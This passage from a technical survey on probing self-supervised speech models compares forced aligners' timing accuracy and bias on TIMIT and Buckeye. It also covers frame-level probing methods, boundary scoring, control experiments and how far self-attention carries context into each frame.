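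The mean difference for word boundaries was 26 milliseconds, although 43 per cent matched to within a millisecond. Two people rarely place a boundary that closely by ear and eye, so many of these matches may be machine boundaries that neither transcriber moved. If so, fully independent transcribers would agree less often than these did.

Other languages have far less hand-corrected material. *Phonetic Segmentation of the UCLA Phonetics Lab Archive* (Chodroff, Pažon and colleagues, 2024) presents VoxAngeles, which has checked transcriptions and phone-level alignments for 95 languages. It contains about 1.5 hours of audio, roughly a minute per language, and is mostly single words. A researcher can use it to check whether a feature for nasals also responds in languages that were rare in the model's training data, but not to study how words run together.

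Zolkepli devised a check on whether people placed a corpus's boundaries by hand, based on the share that fall exactly on a 10-millisecond grid. Programs such as MFA put every boundary on this grid, and people seldom do. In the parts he used for training, 4 per cent of TIMIT's word boundaries and 6 per cent of Buckeye's fall on the grid, compared with 24 per cent in VoxAngeles, where correctors may have left some machine boundaries in place. The figure is 89 per cent in one subset of L2-ARCTIC, a corpus of second-language English, although the corpus documentation describes that subset as aligned by hand.

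### Accuracy on phones

McAuliffe and colleagues compared the hand-corrected phone boundaries with those from MFA and other aligners. The second column here shows which aligners are neural, replacing the asterisks they used.

| Aligner | Neural? | TIMIT: mean error | TIMIT: within 25 ms | Buckeye: mean error | Buckeye: within 25 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA 3.0, ARPAbet | No | 12.1 ms | 83.6% | 13.9 ms | 83.5% |
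| MFA 3.0, Global English | No | 12.4 ms | 83.1% | 15.0 ms | 81.5% |
| MFA 1.0 | No | 16.4 ms | 76.2% | 17.6 ms | 76.2% |
| MAUS | No | 11.3 ms | 86.8% | 18.4 ms | 77.9% |
| MAPS | Yes | 11.5 ms | 86.7% | 26.8 ms | 75.3% |
| Charsiu | Yes | 17.8 ms | 69.7% | 18.4 ms | 71.7% |
| BFA | Yes | 43.6 ms | 28.8% | 47.2 ms | 27.7% |

MFA 3.0 does about equally well on read and conversational speech. MAUS and MAPS (Kelley and colleagues' aligner) are slightly better on TIMIT and clearly worse on Buckeye. MAPS was trained on TIMIT, which probably raises its score there. The ARPAbet models of MFA 1.0 and 3.0 were trained on the same 982 hours, so the improvement between them comes from the method rather than more data. On spontaneous Japanese and Korean, MFA's own models reach mean errors of 10.8 and 14.8 milliseconds.

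Chu and colleagues obtained similar results for MFA on clean audio, with mean phone errors of 11.6 milliseconds on TIMIT and 15.3 on Buckeye. They then added noise, music, background voices or simulated echo. MFA's average error across these four conditions rose to 17.0 milliseconds on TIMIT and 26.1 on Buckeye, while MAPS's error on TIMIT rose from 15.3 to 89.6. Olign aligned phones most accurately, with errors of 8.4 milliseconds on clean TIMIT and 12.7 on clean Buckeye. It is a commercial product of Olewave, where several of the authors work.

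All of these phone errors leave out some difficult cases. McAuliffe and colleagues skip a boundary if the aligner puts a different type of sound beside it than the reference does, such as a vowel instead of a nasal, though this removes less than 1 per cent of the boundaries in Buckeye. Chu and colleagues count a boundary only if the phones on both sides match the reference exactly. Only 43 to 54 per cent of TIMIT's phone boundaries meet this condition, so their mean error leaves out about half of them.

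### Accuracy and bias on words

Word boundaries have larger errors than phone boundaries. McAuliffe and colleagues' summary gives mean errors below 15 milliseconds for MFA 3.0, but only for phones. For word starts, the ARPAbet model's mean error is 19.9 milliseconds on TIMIT and 21.8 on Buckeye, with 66.5 and 70.2 per cent of errors within 25 milliseconds.

Chu and colleagues, who score both starts and ends, report an MFA error of 21.8 milliseconds on clean TIMIT and 30.2 on degraded audio, and 21.3 and 35.6 on Buckeye. Much of the error comes from the beginnings and ends of utterances. Between two words, MFA's error on clean audio is only 14.3 milliseconds. Since about a fifth of the boundaries are utterance edges, the error there must be around 50 milliseconds. This matters for any feature that seems to mark the start or end of speech, because the labels are least accurate there.

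Zolkepli also reports in which direction the errors go. A positive bias means that the aligner's time is later than the human one.

| Aligner, words on clean TIMIT | Mean error | Within 20 ms | Median bias of starts | Median bias of ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA 3.4, ARPAbet | 19.1 ms | 68.2% | −3 ms | +2 ms |
| Qwen3-ForcedAligner | 30.1 ms | 41.0% | −4 ms | −2 ms |
| MMS, PyTorch's procedure | 37.5 ms | 35.0% | +40 ms | −18 ms |
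| WhisperX | 46.9 ms | 29.5% | +60 ms | +1 ms |
| Whisper's attention (stable-ts) | 77.5 ms | 20.6% | −22 ms | −51 ms |

Suppose a HuBERT feature switches on exactly when a word begins. If a researcher used WhisperX's labels, the feature would seem to switch on 60 milliseconds, or three frames, before the word. The researcher could easily conclude that the feature anticipates words, but the effect would disappear with MFA's labels for the same recordings.

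Bias also helps explain why published scores for the same aligner differ so much. On TIMIT words, WhisperX's mean error is 34.3 milliseconds in the comparison by Rousso and colleagues, who scored only word ends, and 110.0 milliseconds in the one by McAuliffe and colleagues, who scored only word starts. Marking starts late and ends accurately would make the second error larger, though a delay of 60 milliseconds is too small to explain the whole difference.

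The accuracy of the time stamps also depends on the program that extracts them from the network's output. Zolkepli ran four such programs on the output of one MMS model, and the mean error ranged from 29.2 to 46.8 milliseconds. The largest error came from a popular package run with its default setting, which extended the last word of an utterance through all the silence after it.

Zolkepli then trained his own aligner, based on Whisper, using only boundaries that people had placed or corrected. On TIMIT words, its mean error is 10.5 milliseconds, and 89.1 per cent of boundaries are within 20 milliseconds. He argues that an aligner with 80 to 90 per cent of its boundaries within 20 to 25 milliseconds already agrees with human annotators as well as they agree with each other, and that beyond this, benchmark scores reflect the annotators' choices. If so, some of his aligner's advantage may come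 from learning the habits of TIMIT's annotators, since he trained it on other speakers from the same corpus.

A forced aligner that is accurate in English may be inaccurate in other languages. On a Dutch corpus of hand-segmented speech, Zolkepli measured a mean word error of 335 milliseconds for MFA's Dutch model. In *Multilingual Word-Level Forced Alignment with Self-Supervised Representations and Learned Dynamic Programming*, Weber, Zehavi and colleagues (2026) found that only 19 per cent of MFA's word boundaries in the same corpus were within 100 milliseconds of the hand-marked ones. Neither study explains why MFA did so poorly. A researcher working in a new language should check a few minutes of labels by hand before using the rest.

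### An error budget for a short phone

At 20 milliseconds per frame, a 65-millisecond phone covers 3.25 frames on average. If one of its boundaries is off by e milliseconds, an average of e / 20 frames get the wrong label because their centres fall in the misplaced stretch. An error of 20 milliseconds always mislabels one frame.

Each phone has two boundaries. If each boundary is equally likely to be placed too far inwards or outwards, the frames labelled with that phone will include, on average, e / 20 frames from neighbouring phones, where e is the mean boundary error in milliseconds and each frame lasts 20 ms. The share of wrong frames is therefore the mean boundary error divided by the length of the phone.

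| Source of the phone boundaries | Mean difference | Wrong frames in a 65 ms phone | Wrong frames in the 148 ms "sh" of "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA 3.0 on TIMIT | 12.1 ms | 19% | 8% |
| MFA 3.0 on Buckeye | 13.9 ms | 21% | 9% |
| A second human transcriber on Buckeye | 17 ms | 26% | 11% |
| MFA on degraded Buckeye audio | 26.1 ms | 40% | 18% |

These figures are rough. The MFA errors are relative to human labels, so they already include the rounding to 10 milliseconds and the annotators' mistakes. The rule also assumes equal errors for long and short phones. Raymond and colleagues found that transcribers placed 73 per cent of the longer phones and 50 per cent of the shorter ones to within a fifth of the phone's average length.

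Most wrong labels are on a phone's first and last frames. The frame nearest the middle of a 65-millisecond phone is at least 22.5 milliseconds from either boundary, so only a boundary error larger than that, toward the middle of the phone, can mislabel it. This is one reason to train a probe on the middle frame alone.

Human disagreement also limits what we can conclude from a boundary score. If a probe finds 79 per cent of Buckeye's phone boundaries to within 20 milliseconds, it agrees with the labels as often as a second transcriber would. A higher score may reflect a real improvement, but it may also mean that the probe has learned one team's labelling conventions.

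Other timing errors add to these. Using wav2vec 2.0's frame centres for Whisper shifts every frame in the same direction by 12.5 milliseconds, about as much as MFA's mean error on phones. Zolkepli found that saving 8,000-sample-per-second audio as MP3 and decoding it again delayed the sound by 138 milliseconds, or nearly seven frames. If a researcher aligns the original file but runs the model on the MP3, even perfect labels will be useless for phones. Cross-correlation finds the shift at which the two files match best, so the researcher can measure the delay and remove it.

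### Pronunciations that nobody used

A dictionary lists how people usually pronounce a word, but they often pronounce it differently in conversation. Chu and colleagues found that the spoken form differed from the standard one for 58.7 per cent of words in the Buckeye corpus. An aligner that has only the standard form must assign time intervals even to phones the speaker didn't say.

In TIMIT's "had your", a single "jh" lasts 36 milliseconds, but a standard dictionary gives a "d" and then a "y" in its place. MFA needs at least 60 milliseconds for two phones, so it would have to take some of that time from the surrounding sounds. A feature for "jh" would then appear to respond to "d" or "y". A label for a phone that is missing from the recording can also misplace the labels after it. Kelley and colleagues describe cascades of such errors that people have to correct by hand.

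Version 3 of MFA has two ways to reduce the problem. It can estimate how often speakers use each listed pronunciation, and it can apply rules that add variants, such as the tap in "water". Adding rules to a model trained on Buckeye lowered its mean phone error from 13.8 to 12.9 milliseconds, but the same step on TIMIT raised the error from 11.9 to 13.1. McAuliffe and colleagues suspect that small corpora contain too few examples to estimate the probabilities well.

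For questions about phones, it is best to use labels that people transcribed from the sound, as in TIMIT and Buckeye. Dictionary labels are closer to phonemes. If a feature is active on the "t" of "top" but inactive on the tap in "water", the tap would count as a miss under dictionary labels, whereas a researcher using TIMIT's labels would see that the feature tracks the phone. When only dictionary labels are available, a researcher can add likely pronunciations to the dictionary and use MFA's quality scores for each utterance to remove the worst alignments.

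### Sharp boundaries in overlapping speech

Every alignment assigns each moment to exactly one phone, even though neighbouring sounds overlap. The sound changes so gradually between a vowel and a glide such as "w" or "y" that any single boundary is partly a convention. Buckeye's transcribers often disagreed even about whether a sound was a glide or a vowel.

Kelley and colleagues tried to account for this overlap by letting an aligner's acoustic model mark several phones as present at once, but this generally didn't improve on MFA. They also let boundaries fall between the 10-millisecond steps. That change put 27.9 per cent more boundaries within 10 milliseconds of the human ones than MFA did, though the sounds themselves still overlap.

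A researcher can instead leave out the frames close to a boundary. With a 20-millisecond margin on each side, a 148-millisecond "sh" keeps about five frames, a 65-millisecond phone keeps one or two, and a 35-millisecond tap keeps none. The margin removes most of the doubtful labels but also the shortest sounds, so the results apply mainly to longer sounds and more careful speech. To keep all the frames, a researcher can plot a feature's average activation against the time from the boundary. A gradual rise over 40 milliseconds then appears as a slope, but errors in the boundaries will also make a sudden change look more gradual.

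Sudden boundaries test a feature's timing better than gradual ones because people and programs can place them more precisely. For example, the burst of a "t" is a better test than the change from "y" to a vowel.

### When the aligner contains the model under study

MMS and WhisperX find word times with networks that build on wav2vec 2.0, so using their labels to test wav2vec 2.0's features is partly circular. If wav2vec 2.0's vectors represent the start of a word 40 milliseconds late, an aligner built on it may place the start equally late, and a feature with the same delay will then seem perfectly timed.

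Training the aligner on human boundaries helps but may not remove the problem. Weber and colleagues combined MMS with a separate detector of phone boundaries and trained the result on TIMIT and Buckeye. Human labels can correct a constant delay in MMS, but where its vectors carry no information about a boundary, the aligner must rely on the other detector. Zolkepli's aligner was the most accurate of those he tested on clean TIMIT, but it likewise builds on Whisper's encoder, so its labels are of doubtful use for testing that encoder's features.

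Some aligners are trained on another aligner's output. *LLM-ForcedAligner* (2026), which presents the slot-filling method that Qwen3-ForcedAligner uses, reports that most of its training boundaries came from MFA and that the model therefore fits MFA's way of placing them. Charsiu also learned from MFA's alignments. A result that holds with both MFA's and Charsiu's labels therefore has weaker support than one that holds with labels from two independent aligners, because MFA and Charsiu may share the same mistakes.

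MFA's standard acoustic model contains no part of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM or Whisper, so it is the safer choice for labelling large amounts of speech when studying any of them. Its errors can still line up with a feature by chance, for example at the edges of utterances. A researcher can test for this by repeating the main measurement on TIMIT or Buckeye, once with the human boundaries and once with MFA's. If a feature's delay is 5 milliseconds with one set and 25 with the other, the 20-millisecond difference comes from the labels.

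## Probing single frames for phones, boundaries and pitch

Once the frames are matched to times and the sounds are labeled, a researcher can test what a single frame's vector contains. For example, HuBERT's frame 26 falls near the middle of the "sh" in TIMIT's "she". Even if a probe can identify "sh" from that vector alone, the information may have come from outside the 25 milliseconds of sound that frame 26 covers, and HuBERT may not use it.

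### From a recording to a trained probe

The researcher runs the whole utterance through the frozen encoder once, saves every frame's vector at every layer, then picks out the frames between the start and end of each phone. de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) call this feature-slicing in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*. Cutting each phone out of the audio before encoding would give different vectors, because the transformer layers could not use the surrounding speech.

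The "sh" runs from 0.467 to 0.615 seconds. The frames centred inside it are 23 to 30 in HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, and 24 to 30 in Whisper.

Each chosen frame gives the probe one training example, a vector x with a label. The simplest probe is linear. It has a set of weights wₖ and a constant bₖ for each phone k, and it computes:

probability of phone k = exp(wₖ · x + bₖ) / sum over all phones j of exp(wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

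Training adjusts only the probe's weights and constants, which total 29,222 for 38 phones and 768 numbers per frame, as in the base models. Adding a hidden layer of 256 units, as in the probes of Tanibata and colleagues, raises the total to 206,630 and lets the probe combine the frame's numbers nonlinearly.

The test recordings should come from speakers who are not in the training data, or the probe may only have learned how a few people pronounce their sounds. De Heer Kloots and colleagues instead analysed a single male reader, which removes differences between voices, but the result may not carry over to another voice.

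Accuracy can mislead when some sounds are much more common than others. In the data of *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026), the most common phoneme makes up 11.6 per cent of the labels, so a probe that always gave that answer would score 11.6 per cent. Macro-F1 corrects for this by counting rare phones as much as common ones. For a phone such as "sh", precision P is the share of the probe's "sh" answers that are right, and recall R is the share of true "sh" frames that the probe labels "sh". The phone's F1 is 2PR / (P + R), and macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over all phones.

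### Which frames to use

| Choice | Training data from the "sh" of "she" in HuBERT | Effect on timing |
|---|---|---|
| Every frame | Frames 23 to 30, as eight examples | Keeps the whole course of the sound, including edge frames with doubtful labels |
| Central frame | Frame 26 | Hides when the information appears and disappears |
| Middle third | Mean of frames 26 and 27 | Hides the edges and loses many short phones |
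| Mean of the segment | Mean of frames 23 to 30 | Hides the order of events within the phone |

A probe that uses every frame needs a rule for frames that straddle a boundary. *Lost but not erased* (2026), a study of the traces that a forgotten language leaves in a speech model, labels each frame with the phoneme that fills most of it. Of the 400 samples in frame 30, 240 come before the "sh" ends, so the frame would be labelled "sh". Training on every frame also gives long sounds more weight, since the "sh" supplies eight examples and the tap in "water" only one or two.

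Labels are most reliable at a segment's central frame, but a good score there doesn't show how long the information lasts. Wang, Yang and Yuan (2025), in *Normalization through Fine-tuning*, trained wav2vec 2.0 to recognise Mandarin tones and syllable endings, labelling only the middle frame of each. The trained model usually predicted the same label at every frame of the segment. They had retrained the encoder as well as the classifier, so that training may have caused some of the spread. To check how long the information lasts in a frozen encoder, a researcher can train a probe on central frames, apply it to all frames and plot its output over time.

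Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-Supervised Speech Representation Model*, averaged the frames in the middle third of each phone to reduce the influence of neighbouring sounds. The middle third of a 35-millisecond tap lasts less than 12 milliseconds, so in about four taps out of ten it contains no frame centre. Only phones of 60 milliseconds or more always have a frame centre in their middle third.

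Averaging the frames in a segment works for any length and suits properties such as word stress that don't occur at a single moment. But averaging loses the order of events, and the frames at the edges include some of the neighbouring sounds. Averaged vectors are therefore poor evidence of when a feature responds.

### Five properties over the course of training

Tanibata and colleagues trained HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 from scratch on 960 hours of audiobooks, saving copies from the hundredth weight update to the end of training. They then trained separate probes on each of the 12 transformer layers in every copy.

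HuBERT's first training stage lasted 250,000 updates. The second stage trained a new model from random weights for 400,000 updates, using targets from the first model's sixth layer. Tanibata and colleagues count the two stages together as 650,000 updates, the same number that wav2vec 2.0 trained for on a single task.

Tanibata and colleagues probed for five properties: phone identity, phone boundaries, pitch in hertz, whether the pitch is above or below the speaker's own median, and which syllable of a word is stressed. For phone identity and boundaries, they used TIMIT's hand-made labels, leaving out the silence class and the two sentences that every speaker reads. They call the classes phonemes, although TIMIT labels phones. For both pitch probes, they used 9.6 hours of read sentences with reference values from a sensor on the speaker's throat. For stress, they averaged the frames of each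 word.

| Property | Measure | Early in training | HuBERT, final (best layer) | wav2vec 2.0, final (best layer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone identity | Macro-F1 | 0.18 at 100 updates | 0.76 (9) | 0.83 (8) |
| Phone boundary, within one frame | F1 | 0.65–0.68 at 100 updates | 0.76 (4) | 0.79 (1) |
| Pitch in hertz | R² | 0.82 by 10,000 updates | 0.89 (1) | 0.92 (1) |
| Pitch relative to the speaker | F1 | 0.74 at 100 updates | 0.85 (7) | 0.86 (5) |
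| Word stress | Macro-F1 | 0.58–0.60 at 100 updates | 0.87 (7) | 0.88 (8) |

Phone identity improved the most. HuBERT's score rose from 0.48 at 5,000 updates to 0.60 at 50,000, and wav2vec 2.0 had reached 0.75 by then. Boundary scores rose by only about 0.1 over training, and at the end all 12 layers scored within a few hundredths of each other. Tanibata and colleagues conclude that a property becomes readable earlier in training the closer it is to the acoustic signal. A boundary usually comes with a change in the spectrum, whereas the same phone can sound quite different depending on context.

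The best layer for phone identity also moved. In HuBERT it was layer 1 at first, layer 5 at the end of the first stage and layer 9 in the second. The new targets are the likelier cause of the last move. Longer training doesn't explain it, because layer 9 was already best when the second model had trained for 250,000 updates, the same number as the first model. The exact layer numbers are less certain, since each model was trained only once and the best layer at 250,000 updates was ahead of the next best by less than 0.002.

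wav2vec 2.0 reached higher final scores than HuBERT, but it also processed more audio during training. Each of its updates used nearly four times as much audio as one of HuBERT's, and over 650,000 updates it processed about six times as much as HuBERT's second model. Its higher scores therefore don't show that its training task is better, and Tanibata and colleagues warn against comparing the two models' absolute scores.

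HuBERT's final scores also vary by phone type, from 0.82 for nasals and 0.81 for fricatives such as "s" to 0.71 for plosives such as "t". Plosives are often short, so a larger share of their frames lie next to a boundary, where labels are least reliable. This could explain some of the gap, though the study doesn't test it.

R² is the share of the variation in pitch that the probe's predictions explain, so an R² of 0.92 leaves 8 per cent unexplained. Some of the variation in hertz is between high and low voices, so a probe could raise its R² by recognising the type of voice. The task based on each speaker's median removes that possibility, and its best layer is in the middle of the network instead of at the bottom. In HuBERT's layer 8, R² for pitch in hertz is only about 0.69. Layer 1 is therefore a good place to start looking for a feature that follows absolute pitch, and the middle layers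 are better for finding one that marks a high point in a speaker's range.

### Scoring boundaries on a 20-millisecond grid

The vowel of "your" begins exactly where the slot of frame 50 does. If the annotator had placed the boundary one sample earlier, the boundary would fall in frame 49. Scoring only the exact frame as correct would count that difference of a sixteenth of a millisecond as an error, even though two people labeling the same speech differ by 17 milliseconds on average. Tanibata and colleagues avoid this by allowing a tolerance of one frame, although they trained the probe on exact boundary frames.

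Scoring with a tolerance also requires a rule for handling several predictions near one boundary. The boundaries around "your" are in frames 48, 50 and 54. Suppose a probe predicts 49, 53, 54 and 55. Every prediction is within one frame of a boundary and every boundary is within one frame of a prediction, so a scoring rule that allows repeated matches would give the probe an F1 of 1.

Under one-to-one matching, each boundary and each prediction can count only once. Tanibata and colleagues match the nearest pairs first. Prediction 54 matches boundary 54, so predictions 53 and 55 are false alarms. Prediction 49 can match boundary 48 or 50, and the other boundary is missed. That gives two hits from four predictions and three boundaries, so precision is 0.50, recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.57.

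The differences are smaller in practice. Strgar and Harwath (2022), in *Phoneme Segmentation Using Self-Supervised Speech Models*, found that lenient scoring raised results by 3 to 4 percentage points for models trained on human labels and by 5 to 7 for models trained without them. They concluded from other groups' code that the previous best results used the lenient rule, so older scores may look better than newer ones only because of how they were calculated.

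Random guesses can score fairly well even under one-to-one matching. TIMIT has about 238,000 phone boundaries in 5.4 hours, or one every 82 milliseconds (about four frames). Suppose a probe marks one frame in three at random. The chance that it marks at least one of the three frames around a boundary is 1 − (2/3)³, or 0.70. Recall would then be at most 0.70 and precision at most 0.52, which limits F1 to just under 0.60. The actual F1 would be slightly lower, because both boundaries of a short phone can be near the same prediction, which can match only one of them.

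At 100 updates, Tanibata and colleagues' boundary probes score 0.65 to 0.68, compared with a final 0.76 to 0.79. Since chance is nearly 0.60, that is only a third to a half of their eventual gain over chance. Boundaries are still readable much earlier than phone identity, but the gap is smaller than the raw scores suggest.

Evenly spaced predictions do better still. In *Blind phoneme segmentation with temporal prediction errors* (2016), regular boundaries on TIMIT have a precision of 57.5 per cent, a recall of 91.0 per cent and an F1 of 70.5, although they ignore the sound completely. (The paper gives their spacing as 5 milliseconds, but these figures fit a spacing of about 50.) A common remedy is the R-value, which penalises extra boundaries more heavily. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Phoneme Segmentation* (2020) gives it as:

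OS = R / P − 1

r₁ = √[(1 − R)² + OS²], r₂ = (R − 1 − OS) / √2

R-value = 1 − (|r₁| + |r₂|) / 2

Here OS measures how many more boundaries the program predicts than the recording contains. The regular boundaries have an OS of 0.58 and an R-value of only 0.47. The best model in the same 2016 comparison has an F1 of 73.9, barely above that of the regular boundaries, but its R-value is 0.76.

Boundary scores can be much better if the classifier can compare neighbouring frames. Strgar and Harwath kept HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 frozen and read all their layers through convolutions that span 19 frames, or 385 milliseconds. With one-to-one matching, they reached an F1 of about 0.93 on TIMIT. Their classifier was also much larger than Tanibata and colleagues' probes, so the gain can't be attributed to the window alone. Still, a boundary is a change between frames, so a probe that reads one frame can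 find it only if that frame's vector already encodes the change.

Some researchers put the frames on a finer grid before scoring them. *A Simple HMM with Self-Supervised Representations for Phone Segmentation* (2024) duplicates each 20-millisecond frame to match a spectrogram with a column every 10 milliseconds. Duplication makes the arrays equal in length but adds no information about where a boundary lies within the 20 milliseconds.

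### Controls for a probe's score

The most basic control is to probe an untrained model. In *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information*, Martin, Gauthier and colleagues (2023) found that probes on a HuBERT with random weights told similar consonants apart better than chance, but less well than probes on trained models. Even random layers preserve much of the information in the sound, and a probe can learn to extract it.

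They also probed a HuBERT trained on sounds other than speech. With the full vectors from the middle layers, probes scored about as well on this model as on the HuBERT trained on speech, so a near-perfect score there would not be evidence that the model had learned anything specific to speech. A difference appeared only when they reduced the vectors to 16 numbers per phone, or 8 for the non-speech model.

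Tanibata and colleagues had no such control, and they acknowledge that the early boundary scores may reflect the network's design and the sound itself. De Heer Kloots and colleagues partly fill this gap by comparing their Dutch models with a wav2vec 2.0 trained on 900 hours of street noise and other everyday scenes. For phones and most other linguistic properties, the Dutch model they followed outperformed the one trained on everyday scenes only after about 10,000 updates. They measured how well the vectors cluster by phone instead of classifier performance, so the 10,000 figure may not apply exactly to Tanibata and colleagues' probes.

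A spectral baseline shows how much a probe can recover from the sound without any network. To compare the network's vectors with spectrograms on the same time scale, Pasad and colleagues averaged or subsampled them until their strides and receptive fields matched.

A probe with a large hidden layer may learn to separate phones that the model itself had not separated, and a linear probe guards against this error. Tanibata and colleagues repeated the phone task without the hidden layer and found the same best layers as before at the three later checkpoints they compared. The average score in HuBERT's top three layers still rose from 0.56 at the end of the first stage to 0.72 at the end of the second. The hidden layer therefore can't have caused the upward shift.

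None of these controls rules out clues from neighbouring sounds. Martin and colleagues tested whether HuBERT treats the "p" of "speak" as a /p/, although it sounds much like the "b" of "beak". A probe could classify it correctly just by detecting the "s" before it, so they added a third class of sounds that also follow an "s" and required the probe to separate all three. The same method works for features. If a feature seems to respond to one sound, the comparison set should include other sounds with the same neighbours.

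### Information from outside the labelled interval

Speaker identification shows that a frame's vector can contain much information from outside the frame's own sound. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the speaker could be identified from a single wav2vec 2.0 frame. A linear classifier was right 6 per cent of the time when given 25 acoustic measurements, such as pitch and loudness, of about 20 milliseconds of sound, and 95 per cent of the time when given the frame's vector in layer 12. The 25 measurements leave out a lot of the sound, so the gap exaggerates the role of context, but it is hard to explain unless the vector includes information from the rest of the recording.

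Pasad and colleagues point out that if information about a phone increases from one layer to the next, self-attention may have brought it in from other frames, and if it decreases, it may have moved to frames outside the phone. An increase may also occur because the deeper layer has only rearranged what the frame already held so that a linear probe can read it.

Mojarad and Tang studied dropped consonants in 6,760 words that end in two consonants, taken from interviews in Washington, DC and Detroit. About half of the words were pronounced without the final consonant. They added the shortened pronunciations to the Montreal Forced Aligner's dictionary and counted a word as shortened if the aligner selected that pronunciation. They averaged the frames of both consonants for full forms, but only those of the first consonant for shortened forms.

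The probes distinguished full forms from shortened ones with roughly 70 to 80 per cent accuracy on speakers who were not in the training data. With shuffled labels, accuracy fell to between 46 and 53 per cent, so the data split doesn't explain the result.

In a second experiment, Mojarad and Tang trained a probe on shortened versions of words that end in "nt" or "nd", where only the "n" of the ending remained. The probe had to identify the missing consonant from the frames of the "n". When they tested it on full forms from other speakers, its accuracy reached 93.5 per cent for wav2vec 2.0 and 95 per cent for Whisper. They conclude that the models represent the shortened forms as variants of the full ones.

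The frames of the "n" contain information about the missing consonant, but it could have several sources. The speaker may have left a faint "t" that the aligner missed. The vowel before the "n" may differ, or the transformer layers may have encoded the whole word. Mojarad and Tang used different speakers for training and testing and limited how often any word could occur, but the same word could still appear in both sets. A probe could then identify the missing "t" by recognising "want". To rule this out, they would have to test on words absent from training.

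They also tested how early in the first consonant the information appears by giving the probe the first 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the consonant's frames. Accuracy rose with each step. In the listening experiments that inspired this method, people hear only the beginning of a word. Here, the encoder had already processed the entire utterance, so even the first frame of the "n" could contain information about a later "t". The rise in accuracy therefore can't show when the clue occurs in the sound. Cutting the audio at each point and running the encoder again would match the listening experiments more closely.

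### Predicting the vector from the labels

A high probe score also does not measure how much of the variation in the vectors a property accounts for. Suppose the 768 numbers in a frame's vector vary independently and by equal amounts, and one of them identifies the speaker perfectly. A probe would then recognise every speaker, although the speaker accounts for only 1/768, or 0.13 per cent, of the variation.

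Shen and colleagues measure this share with what they call an encoding probe, which works in the opposite direction. It takes what is known about a moment of speech, including the phone, the speaker, acoustic measurements, the word and its grammatical role, and predicts the frame's vector with a linear regression. The measure of error is:

unexplained variance = sum of squared errors / total sum of squares = 1 − R²

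They fit the regression once with every type of information and again with one type left out. The increase in unexplained variance measures what that type adds beyond the others. They used about 230,000 single frames from audiobooks, with at most 15 from each utterance and no pooling.

For the standard wav2vec 2.0, the two methods rank speaker and phone in opposite orders. An ordinary probe identifies the speaker with 94.5 per cent accuracy in the best layer and the phone with 70.3 per cent, when every class counts equally. In the encoding probe, however, phones and acoustic measurements each contribute more than the speaker. In a version that Shen and colleagues retrained to recognise speakers, an ordinary probe can still read phones from the top layers, yet phones explain almost none of the variation in those layers.

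Comparing types of information is less reliable than comparing models, because a type described by more numbers can explain more. When Shen and colleagues reduced the description of each word from 100 numbers to 25, its contribution fell to about 57 per cent of what it had been.

The encoding probe is useful for timing because it can work without sharp phone boundaries. Shen and colleagues gave it another program's estimate of the probability of every phone at each moment, which explained the vectors better than a single phone label did. A researcher could also add the previous and next phones as separate types of information and measure what each contributes. This would extend Choi and colleagues' finding that one frame carries information about the previous, current and next phones.

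Neither direction of probing shows what the model uses. A property that explains 0.13 per cent of the variation may still decide the output if later layers weight it heavily, while one that explains much more may have no effect. Shen and colleagues describe their method as observational for this reason. To test whether the model uses a property, a researcher has to change the vector, for example by removing the direction that a probe found for "sh", and then check whether its predictions for "sh" get worse while those for other sounds stay the same.

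## How much surrounding sound one frame carries

HuBERT's front end computes each frame from 25 milliseconds of sound, but in the upper layers the frame's vector can also hold information about the speaker, the next phone or a word spoken a second earlier. Self-attention brings in most of this additional information. To match a feature to an interval, a researcher needs to know how far away the information can come from and whether information about a sound stays in the frames where the sound occurred.

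### How self-attention mixes distant frames

Each self-attention layer contains several heads, and each head computes a weighted average over the frames:

output for frame t = sum over all frames τ of a(t, τ) × v(τ)

Here v(τ) is a vector that the head computes from frame τ, and the weights a(t, τ) are positive and add up to 1. The formula sets no limit on distance, so frame 0 can affect frame 700 in a single layer. A convolutional layer with kernel width 3 and stride 1 carries information only one frame further in each direction, so a network of such layers would need 700 of them to do the same.

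Attention weights are a poor measure of context because, by the sixth layer, v(τ) already includes information from other frames. For example, all of frame 50's attention weight may be on frame 51, but frame 51 may already contain information from frame 90 that was added two layers earlier.

Limiting context by blocking attention has the same problem. In *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, EllenaR (2023) let each frame of the smallest Whisper encoder attend only to the k nearest frames on either side, then compared the transcripts of one short clip. With k = 100, the original sentence was still recognisable. With k = 75, its first two words were missing and its ending was garbled, and with k = 10 the transcript was empty. In each layer, about four of the six heads could be limited to k = 10 without harm, so one or two heads per layer do most of the long-distance mixing.

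The limit of 75 frames, or 1.5 seconds, applies to each layer separately. Information can move 75 frames in each layer, so after four layers it can come from 300 frames away, or 6 seconds. To find the effective context, a researcher has to change the sound and measure how the frame's vector changes.

### Removing the surrounding sound

Meng and colleagues measured this in two ways. In their truncation test, they kept frame t and the W frames on each side of it, removed everything else and ran the model again. They then measured the distance between the old and new vectors for frame t and averaged it over many frames. They didn't remove single frames, because the model can infer much of what a missing frame contained from its neighbors.

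The test used the base version of HuBERT and recordings of people reading newspaper articles, 7.8 seconds long on average. It also measured the errors of a linear phone probe, trained on each layer, as the window shrank. The probe's error rate was close to normal once the window was 2 seconds long in total. The vectors themselves needed a window of 4 seconds, which gives the estimate of 2 seconds on either side. Sound between one and two seconds away therefore still changes the vector a little, but rarely changes which phone a probe identifies from it.

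Cutting the clip can have side effects when this test is repeated on other models. Truncation changes the clip's statistics, which the base version of wav2vec 2.0 uses to normalise its first layer. Replacing the distant sound with other speech of similar loudness avoids most of this change, and doesn't create an artificial beginning and end near the frame.

Meng and colleagues also tested how much future audio HuBERT needs. They ran it on a sliding window and applied the layer 9 probe without retraining the probe. The phone error rate was 11.9 per cent with the full recording, 12.5 per cent with all of the past but only 400 milliseconds of the future, and 13.7 per cent with 2 seconds of the past and 400 milliseconds of the future. So for identifying phones, most of the useful future context lies within the next 20 frames, or about five phones at TIMIT's average of one every 82 milliseconds.

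### Measuring small changes with gradients

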